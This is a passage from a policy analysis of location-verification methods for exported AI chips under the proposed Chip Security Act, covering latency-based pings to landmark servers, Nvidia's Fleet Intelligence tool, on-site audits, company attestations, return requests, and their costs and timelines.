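Landmarks matter most near a restricted border. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so a chip in Seoul could take several milliseconds to answer a landmark in the city and still show that it isn't in China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, and a chip there would need to answer a local landmark in little more than a millisecond. IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to check worldwide that chips are outside restricted countries. Regions like South America and Australia would need only a few each, while parts of East and Southeast Asia might need one for each large city.

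### A late reply clears nobody

A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, by way of Stockholm and Munich, when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. IAPS also found that an average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. For a reply that takes 356 ms, the formula shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km of the landmark, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

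A genuine reply from a chip in Shanghai therefore can't prove that the chip is there, because a chip in Tokyo with a bad connection could give the same result. A ping system can only clear a chip or fail to clear it. Chips that aren't cleared might be smuggled, but they might also be switched off, behind a firewall or on a congested network.

Enforcers would need other evidence to sort these cases. One clue is a change in response time. If a chip that used to answer in 3 ms starts to take 40 ms, somebody may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet provider. The later IAPS proposal recommends comparing readings over hours or days and flagging a chip only when suspicious results persist. It also recommends checking the route that messages take and asking internet providers about unusual delays.

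Each landmark places the chip within a circle, so using several narrows its location to the area where the circles overlap. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by an advocacy group and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, explains this method well, though GeoComply has an obvious interest in the result. Many such systems also estimate where in the overlap the chip probably is. This estimate can be much tighter than the physical bound, but it is less certain. In the IAPS proposal, landmarks ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance on local networks, and the proposal sets the limit so that about 95 per cent of the observed pairs fall within it. A result outside that limit is therefore unusual but not impossible.

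### Time spent signing

The server's measurement includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature, which the server cannot separate from travel time. If the Singapore reply spent 2 ms on the network and the chip took 5 ms to sign, the server would measure 7 ms, and its fibre bound would grow from 200 km to 700 km. That bound would still rule out China. Near Hanoi, the same delay would make the reading useless, because the extra 500 km would reach into China.

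A server could subtract only the minimum time that signing is guaranteed to take. If that minimum is *s*, the bound becomes *d* ≤ *v* · (*t* − *s*) / 2. With a guaranteed minimum of 4 ms, the 7 ms reply would allow 300 km. If the server subtracted the average signing time instead, a chip that signed faster than average could be farther away than the bound allowed. Tee and Happel (2026) point out the same difficulty in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*: variation in computing time can hide the extra travel time of a chip that has moved.

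Nobody seems to have published a measured signing time for the H100. Ordinary processors can produce this kind of signature in about a millisecond or less, but the small security controller inside an AI chip may be much slower. Firmware could avoid much of this delay by setting up a shared temporary key before the timing starts, because a reply that uses such a key takes far less computing than a full signature. The encrypted connection in the IAPS proposal would allow this, provided the temporary key stayed inside the AI chip and not in the processor beside it. Claims of accuracy within a few tens of kilometres depend on how quickly the chip can reply, and no timings for a real design seem to have been published.

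### What current chips have and what they lack

Nvidia's recent chips already have most of what they need to show where they are. Every H100 has its own secret key and a matching certificate from Nvidia, and it can sign a report on its firmware and settings. Nvidia built this feature, called attestation, for confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from whoever runs the data centre. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows customers how to run attestation remotely on servers with several H100s. Nvidia can also update the firmware involved.

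A customer who requests an attestation report already sends a random number and gets back a signed answer, which is most of what a location ping requires. The ping also needs a reply quick and regular enough to time, and a way to reach the landmarks. IAPS lists two additions: firmware that would provide a narrow channel for a challenge to reach the chip's security controller and a signature to come back, and a separate program that would communicate with the landmark servers. The chip wouldn't need an accurate clock, because the landmark can do all the timing. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think this would be "that much work" for Nvidia. Nvidia has since built location software on the same principle, which times messages to the company's own servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location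 verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

Data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside, so chip owners would have to let the landmarks' pings through. Owners can also run an H100 with confidential computing switched off, which would disable any location feature that depended on that mode. IAPS thinks AMD's chips probably contain a suitable security processor, but it is more confident about Nvidia's.

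Not everyone agrees that existing chips are good enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe remote location checks as a job for newly made chips, or for a second processor added beside an existing one, and expect that either would need better protection against tampering. But they are addressing a harder problem than IAPS, which asks what would help export officials catch smugglers. They ask what the United States and China could rely on to check each other under a treaty, when any attempt to cheat would have a state's resources behind it. An H100 with new firmware might well be good enough for catching smugglers but not for verifying a treaty.

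### The H100 prototype and other tests

Supporters of the bill often mention that somebody has already made this work on an H100. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype but call it "rudimentary". CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the bill's critics by an AI safety advocacy group, refers to more than one working prototype. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the landmarks in the demonstration ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's servers. None of the three sources names the builders or gives the distances they tested, the errors they measured or the time the chip took to sign.

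The prototype is therefore decent evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange and that rented servers can act as landmarks, but it is not evidence of accuracy. Google Cloud Run may not be a good choice for accuracy, because Google carries much of its traffic over a private network, and the later IAPS proposal advises against landmarks on private networks that can add delay. There is no public sign that the builders tested the system near a border, on thousands of chips at once, or against an owner trying to defeat it.

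Alpay and Alpay (2026) provide better numbers for the timing half of the method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented AI chips from cloud companies and checked whether the machines were where the companies claimed. For an Nvidia B200, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices at registered locations. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, one reported a time that was physically impossible from its registered location, so they discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data centre. The closest device got its reply in 0.79 ms, so it was at most 79 km from the machine. The readings also ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

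They were less precise where the measuring points were farther away. For a rented V100, an older Nvidia chip, the nearest useful device could only show that the machine was within 298 km of it, and the readings placed the machine within 270 km of its declared site. In an earlier test, a rented machine in Sofia timed its own messages to public servers. The smallest circle this gave for its location had a radius of 3,168 km, which excluded New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik.

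These tests show that, with enough landmarks nearby, ordinary internet timing can be much more precise than the country-level check that the June 2026 text requires. They don't show that a chip can prove its own location, because the reply came from the network connection of the machine that held the chip and wasn't signed with the chip's key. The false locations tested were also mostly thousands of kilometres away, whereas an enforcer near a border might have to tell apart two sites 100 km apart.

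Academic work on locating ordinary internet servers gives similar figures. The IAPS proposal cites a European study with 80 landmarks that reached a median error below 100 km, and a US study with 450 landmarks and comparable precision. Half the errors were larger than the median, which is acceptable in the middle of a large permitted country but much less so near its border. CAIS Action Fund says a ping can place a chip within about 50 miles, or 80 km. The B200 test achieved almost exactly that with its closest device, so the figure is fair for good conditions but too optimistic for a data centre far from any landmark.

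### Readings can be falsified

A determined owner can interfere with a ping. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone might make replies slower or faster than they should be, or take control of a landmark. Slower replies are the least dangerous, because they only widen the area in which the chip could be. The ping then can't confirm that the chip is somewhere permitted, and an area that covers half the globe is itself suspicious. A falsely quick reply is worse, since it could let a chip in China pass the check. GeoComply's claim that it is physically impossible to make a chip appear closer than it is holds only for the device that replies, and only if the server applies the vacuum bound. That device might not be the chip, if something else has answered with the chip's credentials.

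Location verification therefore depends heavily on the secret key. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and that removing it would take highly specialised tools. But smugglers have physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by people with such access.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny differences left over from manufacturing, which would not require a stored key. Their program produced distinctive results on each of 24 Nvidia H200s and identified the right one 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, or every time from the better of two. But a run takes about 2.9 seconds, and if that varied by one per cent, or 29 ms, the limit on the chip's distance, based on signal speed in fibre, would loosen by 2,900 km. They have not yet shown that the differences stay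 the same as a chip ages, heats up or moves. For now, the method is a promising way to check which chip is answering, but it is poorly suited to measuring the chip's distance from its response time.

How much these weaknesses undermine a reading depends on who owns the chip. IAPS expects even an imperfect system to deter companies that would be badly hurt by getting caught. It also expects the system to make cheating awkward for those willing to take the risk but wanting to stay hidden, since they would have to keep up a consistent false location every time a landmark checked the chip. A state that doesn't mind discovery would be harder to deter, though it would still have to pay for the deception and keep it running. The main defences IAPS suggests are more landmarks near high-risk sites and a central registry of where each chip should be. The registry would give a smuggler fewer false locations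 to choose from.

Even a genuine reading shows only where the chip was when it replied. Between pings, somebody could switch the chip off and ship it elsewhere, and the first sign would be a missing reply. The method also can't start until somebody installs the chip and connects it to a network, and some secure data centres never connect theirs. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't answer a ping, so a shipment of chips could reach China before any landmark received a reply from them.

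## Could the firmware route be ready in 180 days or a year?

Getting one H100 to answer a ping in a demonstration is much easier than getting every exported chip to do it reliably. To meet the bill's first deadline with pings, a chipmaker would have to finish the firmware, connect its chips to landmark servers, install the update before export and send results to BIS. It could probably do this within a year, but only if it started before Commerce had specified its requirements.

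The time needed also depends on whom the system has to stop. A basic version would show which country a chip is in, for recent chips that already hold a secret key, and would catch owners who make little effort to cheat. A hardened version would have to work even when an owner opens the machine, interferes with the network or takes over a landmark. Outside experts would need to attack this version before anyone could rely on it.

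### The tasks and their order

No chipmaker seems to have published a task-by-task schedule. The table gives rough estimates for a company that wants a basic version and whose chips already hold keys. These estimates are inferred from what current chips contain and how quickly Nvidia released related software, so any of them could be off by a month or two.

| Task | Rough time | When it can start |
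|---|---|---|
| Settle the specification | 1–2 months | At once |
| Write and test the firmware and the software that relays its replies | 3–5 months | Once there is a draft specification |
| Match the chips' keys to owners and sites | 1–3 months | At once |
| Rent, secure and calibrate landmark servers | 2–4 months | At once |
| Sign and release the update | 1 month | After testing |
| Install it on new products before export | 1 month, then continuously | After release |
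| Set up reports to BIS | 2–4 months | At once, but the final rule decides the details |

Writing the specification, writing and testing the firmware, releasing it and installing it have to happen in that order, and together they take six to nine months. The other tasks can be done at the same time. Writing and testing the firmware takes the longest, so the finishing date depends mainly on that step if a company starts early, but on when Commerce issues instructions if the company waits for them.

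A single chipmaker could settle its own specification in weeks, but a rule for the whole industry needs more agreement. IAPS's first paper on the subject left open who would check locations, which protocol the chips would use and where their keys would be kept. Onni Aarne of IAPS argues in a talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, that much of the technology for this kind of verification exists, but that governments can't mandate it without precise standards.

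Writing the firmware may be a modest job, as the former Intel engineer James Petrie suggested. Scott Best, a security director at the chip-technology company Rambus, was also fairly unworried about the engineering, telling Semiconductor Engineering that the problem of trusting a ping was "solvable with authenticated network connectivity". Testing is likely to take longer than writing the firmware, because a faulty update could disable expensive machines or give attackers a new way in. The chipmaker would have to repeat the tests for each generation of chip.

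Recent Nvidia chips already leave the factory with a secret key, so giving each chip one, a step in Avellar and Grunewald's update, would take less work than they imply. But there is no record of which owner and site each key belongs to. Nvidia could start a register from its own shipments, but it would go out of date whenever a reseller sold a chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register at BIS, and warn that including re-exports from third countries would require cooperation that some governments may not give.

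IAPS originally expected buying and installing landmarks to be the most expensive and complicated part of the project. It later proposed renting servers from cloud companies, which is easier. Renting takes days, but measuring how delay relates to distance on each local network takes longer, and operators have to keep updating the measurements as the networks change. IAPS also proposes spreading the landmarks across several hosting companies, so that an attack on one company can't bring down the whole network.

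The update would need new reference values as well as a digital signature. Nvidia explains that its attestation service compares each chip's measurements with reference values that the company generates when it builds the chip's start-up firmware. Updated chips would fail this check against the old values. Server builders would probably also want to test the update on their own machines.

The firmware is easiest to install on new products, because the chipmaker or server builder can load it before shipping. The customer still has to let pings through the firewall and run any program that relays them.

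Reporting to BIS is the task a company can control least. Huizenga's June 2026 text of the bill would have Commerce ask for comments on who must report and how companies should securely share and submit information. Commerce would also have to work out how the rule applies in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. A company could build its own database in the meantime, but it couldn't finish the connection to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that companies upload compliance documents to an online platform, which BIS would have to build first.

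### What the published estimates cover

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both estimates come from IAPS but rest on different assumptions.

In its first paper, IAPS estimated that a complete software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed at most several dozen landmarks. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, figures that IAPS called extremely tentative. At the top of those ranges, 36 landmarks would cost about $810,000 over three years. That would leave less than $200,000 for the firmware, testing and staff, which seems too little.

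The higher range comes from 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. The figure of 500 servers is in line with research cited by AI Frontiers, which found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Even $12.5 million a year is little for a large chipmaker. Spread over a million chips that can each sell for tens of thousands of dollars, it comes to $12.50 per chip.

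Firmware and servers are only part of the cost. Chipmakers would have to support customers whose chips fail a check and pay outside specialists to attack the system. Customers' staff would have to handle installation and firewalls. Somebody would also have to investigate the failed checks. If one per cent of 100,000 chips failed for innocent reasons, there would be 1,000 chips to investigate, although many would probably be in the same few data centres. These costs are unlikely to make the scheme unaffordable, but the work takes time, and a bigger budget can't speed up all of it.

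Published estimates of the time needed are weaker than those of the cost. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that implementation could take as little as six months, which is a best case. Avellar and Grunewald include pings among methods that are "implementable in approximately one year", but they used that period as a condition for including a method in their paper and did not work it out from a schedule. Their judgement still supports a one-year deadline in general terms, because they considered what BIS and exporters could do with existing technology and legal powers, but it does not show that any particular company could meet the deadline.

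### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia has already done part of this work, so its fleet-management software is the best available check on the estimates. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service, still in development, that customers would install themselves. A program on each server, called an agent, collects data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload, errors and settings, which operators see on a dashboard. The agent can't change how a chip works.

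The company told Wccftech that it had also developed technology to indicate which country a chip is operating in. It had demonstrated this privately and was beginning to offer it to customers. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reported that the technology relies on timing and is about as accurate as looking up an IP address. That would usually be enough to identify a country.

Nvidia published version 0.3.4 of the agent on March 3 (NVIDIA, 2026) and had reached version 1.2.1 by April 28. It made the full service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May. Nvidia went from announcement to general release in five or six months, about as long as the bill originally allowed. But it had started work before the announcement, wrote its own specification, and didn't have to satisfy a regulator.

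Fleet Intelligence also seems to have avoided some of the firmware work. The agent is ordinary server software that requests signed evidence through functions the chip already has. A basic location check could work the same way. New firmware might be needed only near a restricted border, as in Hanoi, where the chip's signing time matters.

The product is less complete than the announcement suggested. NVIDIA's launch post describes inventories, alerts and integrity checks, but does not mention locating chips by delay. The product groups machines at the same site into "compute zones", but according to the agent's manual, NVIDIA's *Usage*, the compute zone is an optional label that the customer enters. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* show that version 1.9 of the service does have fields for a location and for a compute zone's location. It is unclear how much of that information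 comes from timing and how much from the customer.

Coverage also varies by chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of the company's data-centre chips: Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It supports attestation only on the newer two. The H100 can also sign attestation reports, but the product launched without attestation for it, and Nvidia does not say why. This suggests that a chipmaker cannot assume a feature will be ready on every generation at the same time.

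On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips over the internet) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and BIS audits use its records, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. That is a respectable number for a new product, but still small, since Nvidia runs several hundred thousand chips in its own cloud service alone.

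### What a voluntary tool shows about a mandatory one

The voluntary phase is good evidence that the software runs on busy machines and that ordinary customers can install it. It provides little evidence about smugglers, who had no reason to sign up. Tom's Hardware pointed out this weakness when Nvidia announced the tool. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but declined to say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

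An operator can delete the agent's credentials with one command, after which it stops sending data to Nvidia. An operator can also change or erase the compute zone label. This is reasonable in a maintenance tool, which was the agent's original purpose, but in a compliance tool it would let a dishonest owner easily avoid verification unless dropping out had consequences.

Nvidia's new requirement could supply them. If a neocloud has to keep its chips enrolled to buy more, it will have to explain any chip that disappears. Fleet Intelligence runs daily integrity checks on the newer generations, so a gap could show up long before anyone had moved a rack of servers to China and restarted it. Nvidia also plans to continue visiting customers' sites after shipment. These measures work best on companies that expect to remain customers, because a shell company that plans to divert one shipment and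 then vanish has much less to lose.

Honest buyers may accept such a condition more readily than chipmakers fear. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, said the Illinois company, which has a regional base in Malaysia, would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He worried that the extra checks would slow down business with customers who had already passed screening.

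Nvidia has also offered customers Fleet Intelligence, a tool that uses timing to determine which country its newest chips are in. It would now be awkward for the company to argue under the bill's feasibility clause that this is infeasible on those chips. Other chipmakers could still make that argument about their own products.

### AMD, Intel and Google

Other companies' readiness is harder to judge. Even if AMD's chips have a suitable security processor, the company would still need a location service and a network of landmarks. If AMD had to start from the specification, it would need the full six to nine months, and longer if its chips lacked a usable key.

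Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, checks that a server is in a secure state. When the server contains an Nvidia chip, Trust Authority passes the chip's evidence to Nvidia's service and includes Nvidia's answer in its own result. This establishes what the chip is and what it is running, but not where it is. An independent landmark operator might likewise depend on Nvidia to confirm each chip's identity, in which case an outage at Nvidia could leave many compliant chips unverified.

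Google also designs AI chips and runs many of them in its own data centres, so Commerce might let it account for those chips itself instead of using pings. Google could therefore meet a one-year deadline easily even if it had no ping system, while a smaller company that sells all its chips to others could find the same deadline hard to meet.

### The chips already in use

Both the original text of the bill in the U.S. Congress and the June 2026 version cover a chip only when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that stays with its owner, whether in Frankfurt or Texas, would need no update. The bill would therefore not require anyone to update all the world's AI chips within a year, which a critic might call impossible because there are tens of millions of them.

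Most of the work would be on new exports, which the chipmaker can prepare before they leave. Finished products in a warehouse on the day of the deadline would need the update before they could ship, and so would spare parts. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a foreign operator with 100,000 chips would import about 450 replacements a year.

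Second-hand sales are more difficult. The seller would have to install the update before handing over the chips, and the maker might not offer one for an old model. Commerce could accept an inspection in such cases. Otherwise, some owners might no longer be able to legally resell their chips abroad.

The bill's narrow reach makes the deadline much easier to meet, but it also limits what the first year could achieve. Landmarks still couldn't locate chips that smugglers had already taken to China. They also couldn't locate chips exported legally before the deadline unless the owners chose to update them, and an owner planning an illegal resale would be very unlikely to do so. Smugglers would also have a reason to stock up before the rule took effect. Pings would become more useful each year as new chips replaced old ones.

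### Engineering time and rulemaking time

Under the June 2026 text, Commerce could issue its final rule 365 days after enactment, the same day the requirement falls due. The table shows what happens to a project of six to nine months, counted as 180 to 270 days, if Commerce uses all the time it has.

| When the chipmaker starts | Basic version ready | Compared with the one-year deadline |
|---|---|---|
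| At enactment | Day 180–270 | 95–185 days early |
| After the report, day 210 | Day 390–480 | 25–115 days late |
| After the proposed rule, day 270 | Day 450–540 | 85–175 days late |
| After the final rule, day 365 | Day 545–635 | 180–270 days late |

Only a chipmaker that starts at enactment finishes in time. Starting then is risky because Commerce might choose audits instead, or require something the chipmaker's design can't do. The risk is limited, though, because any ping system needs a chip that can return a prompt, signed reply, whoever times it. The details most likely to change are the distance limits, the report format and who runs the landmarks, and all of these can be settled on the servers without another firmware update. A sensible company would therefore start with the chip and leave the server side until Commerce had decided.

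A product that matched the proposed rule on day 364 could still violate the final rule on day 365 if Commerce had changed an important term. The chipmaker might then have to hold back exports while it corrected the product. The June text lets Commerce allow reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism that fails, but only as part of a reporting duty.

Commerce could avoid most of this by moving faster than the law requires. If it announced its choice on day 90, a chipmaker that began work then would finish between day 270 and day 360. Commerce could also phase in the requirement, perhaps starting with the newest chips or the riskiest destinations, and say so in its report to Congress.

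### 180 days and one year

For a basic version, 180 days is possible but tight. Six months is the best case in both IAPS's estimate and the task table, so a single failed round of tests would use up the margin. If the Chip Security Act had become law on May 15, 2025, the day Huizenga introduced it, the requirement would have been due on November 11. Nvidia announced its software that December and released it fully in May 2026. At that pace it would have missed the deadline by about six months, though it might well have moved faster under a legal duty.

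Nvidia now has a working agent, servers that measure delay, and daily attestation on its two newest chip generations, so it could probably add a signed location check to those chips in 180 days. That timing is less certain for Hopper chips, and a company with no existing product would probably miss the deadline.

A basic version could realistically be ready in one year. Nvidia should be able to meet that deadline on recent chips, and AMD plausibly could if its hardware is as suitable as IAPS believes. Both would have to start at enactment or soon after, unless Commerce made its choice early.

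A hardened version could not be ready in 180 days, because outsiders can't properly attack a system until a basic version exists. If the basic version takes six to nine months, and attacks and corrections take another three to six, a second release and installation would bring the total to 11 to 17 months. One year is therefore barely possible, and unlikely. Avellar and Grunewald rate pings as hard to evade even for well-funded buyers linked to a state, but that rating is their judgement rather than a test result. They also describe how such a buyer could use private fibre lines to make replies arrive sooner.

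Even this schedule covers only the weaknesses that software can fix. Tee and Happel warn that an owner with physical access might still extract a chip's key, and no update can rule that out. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, accepts that tamper-proof mechanisms built into the chip would be harder to fool but would need significant further research and development. It sees pings as a cheap deterrent in the meantime, especially for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips at once.

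## Could the law be satisfied without a new feature on the chip?

Commerce could meet the one-year deadline without changing the chips or their firmware. The June 2026 text counts pings, periodic on-site audits and company attestations as chip security mechanisms. It also lets Commerce accept any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted a chip to a listed country. One such method could be ordering an owner to send in particular chips at short notice.

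The requirement applies when chips are exported, but an inspector can visit a data centre only after the chips arrive. At the time of export, an exporter can show only that the buyer has agreed to let inspectors in. If Commerce chose audits, exporters could therefore comply on the first day by signing a contract that allows inspections, months before anyone visited a site.

### On-site audits

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection would work. The data centre first sends in its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and its shipping records. Inspectors then count the chips, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list, take photographs that record the time and place, and file a report. BIS could do this itself or leave it to private auditors, but it does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

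How much an inspector finds depends on how much is missing. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips has gone from a large site, and the inspector looks for *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 29 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If one per cent are missing, it takes about 300. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a buyer who has diverted a whole shipment but poor at catching one who sells a few chips. An audit can also detect a move from Singapore to Johor, which a ping could easily miss. It works on chips that are still in their crates, but it can't show where missing chips went.

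In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that importers hire an auditor accredited by BIS, such as a large accountancy firm or an inspection company like SGS. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that didn't carry it out. He estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could start the programme in two to five months and that running it would take six to 14 employees. A basic firmware system would probably take longer to start, at six to nine months. BIS could also prepare while still writing its rule, whereas a chipmaker that starts that early has to guess what the rule will require.

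Grunewald calculates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. Even if inspectors never overlooked a missing chip, they would need roughly a 39 per cent chance of visiting that chip's site each month. Seventy visits can provide that chance only if they concentrate on the very large data centres that hold most of the chips. Small buyers would be inspected much less often, unless BIS told auditors to give more weight to risk than to size.

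The programme would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly $3,000 a visit. Grunewald calls this an upper bound, because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods, but $3,000 seems low for a visit that involves travel, a careful count and a report. Even at ten times the price, the programme would cost only $25 per chip each year.

BIS could not do much of this work with its present staff. According to Grunewald, it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year on all the goods it controls. A million AI chips would need about 840 visits a year, more than half that total. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that BIS needed to strengthen its end-use checks under the Russia and Belarus controls. A month later, the office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry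 and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded that BIS had done too little to enforce its controls on China and Hong Kong.

### The Super Micro case

Inspectors can also be fooled. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, accusing them of diverting hundreds of AI servers to customers in China. The indictment alleges that the scheme included staging dummy servers for inspectors to find.

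If the allegation is true, inspectors need to do more than count boxes and read labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that they confirm that the machines work, check the credentials of the staff who show them round, and look for signs of tampering. For stronger proof, an inspector could have a running chip identify itself with its secret key, which a replica couldn't do. The best audit would therefore depend on the same built-in feature as a ping, and would be harder to do on chips that lack it.

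Rehman raises a simpler problem with the word "periodic". The bill does not require audits to be random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its rule, which nothing in the bill's text prevents.

Inspectors also see only the sites on their list. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early reliance on facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The comparison is only partly apt, because an empty rack in Malaysia gives an export official enough reason to investigate, even if the official hasn't found a hidden data centre in China.

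The bill's sponsors, Cotton and Huizenga, drew a different lesson from the case. In a letter released by Senator Cotton's office (2026) on March 20, they cited the dummy servers and asked Commerce to start requiring "technical anti-diversion solutions" without waiting for Congress to pass the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill six days later, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment had added urgency. But the text the committee approved would let Commerce rely on audits alone.

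### Company attestations

Attestations would probably be the quickest method to start. A large cloud company already has to keep track of its equipment, so it would mainly need to turn those records into a regular signed statement. Commerce would have to decide what the statement must contain, how often to require it and which foreign companies to trust. Nobody seems to have published a schedule for this, but a few months looks realistic, especially as BIS already receives twice-yearly reports from the data centres it has approved in advance.

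The June text's condition of secure control also covers the repair and disposal of chips. That matters because an employee could hide a theft by recording a working chip as broken or scrapped. A reseller couldn't meet the condition, because it gives up control of the chips when it sells them. It is unclear whether a trusted foreign provider would have to meet it, since the wording mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries.

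An attestation can reveal theft by an employee or a delivery that never arrived if the company is honest and counts carefully, but it can't reveal fraud by the company itself. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes this point about end-use certificates and letters of assurance. These are statements by the people an auditor may need to doubt, and anyone who intends to evade the controls will sign a false one.

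A false attestation would violate export-control law, and the threat of punishment helps deter big cloud companies, which have a great deal to lose. It has less effect on a shell company that expects to disappear. An American headquarters doesn't guarantee honesty either, since the defendants in the Super Micro case were tied to an American company.

Attestations also stop being useful once the company sells its chips. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even when the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

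### Return requests at short notice

BIS could also require owners to send chips in for inspection instead of sending inspectors to the chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which BIS or an accredited auditor would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

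The sampling formula for audits applies here too. A buyer who had diverted an entire shipment would fail the first request, while one who had diverted one chip in a hundred would probably pass dozens of requests. The short deadline makes it likely that a returned chip was already in the country, but it doesn't show which building it came from. Staff would also have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

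The slowest part would be the central registry of chips and owners from which BIS would choose. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A trial on that scale looks possible within a year, but a worldwide programme would probably take longer unless foreign governments and resellers cooperate unusually quickly.

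The burden on an honest owner would be small. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and BIS could keep a stock of spares to lend while a chip was away.

### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald rate each method for how established it is, how reliably it would detect a violation and how much access it requires.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
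| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Pings | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The effectiveness ratings cover three kinds of opponent, namely well-funded buyers linked to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. "High" means that all three would find the method difficult to evade, "medium" that a sophisticated opponent could get round it, and "low" that a moderately well-resourced one could defeat it alone. The ratings are based on the authors' judgement, not on tests. The "high" for inspections is reasonable if inspectors take the recommended precautions,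 but too generous if they only read labels.

The paper does not rate the attestations described in the bill. The closest methods it does rate are document tracing (low) and independent audits of how well exporters screen their customers (medium).

Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests "high", but CSET rates them lower. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a good method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET judges that only physical inspections and pings meet all four criteria, and that inspections by mail and by video both fall short on security. The disagreement may partly reflect how much each group trusts embassy staff to spot a substitute chip, and a trial could settle how well they do it.

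CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The result depends on the ranges CSET chose for cost and evasion, but it is a strong reason to doubt that audits would be cheaper in the long run.

### What the official cost estimate covers

The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (May 1, 2026), projects that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees under the committee-approved version. At an average of $240,000 a year each, they would cost $12 million over 2026–2031. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

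The estimate assumes that these employees would write the rules, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. It does not mention carrying out inspections or supervising private auditors. Grunewald's audit programme alone would need six to 14 people, so ten may be too few if Commerce relies heavily on audits.

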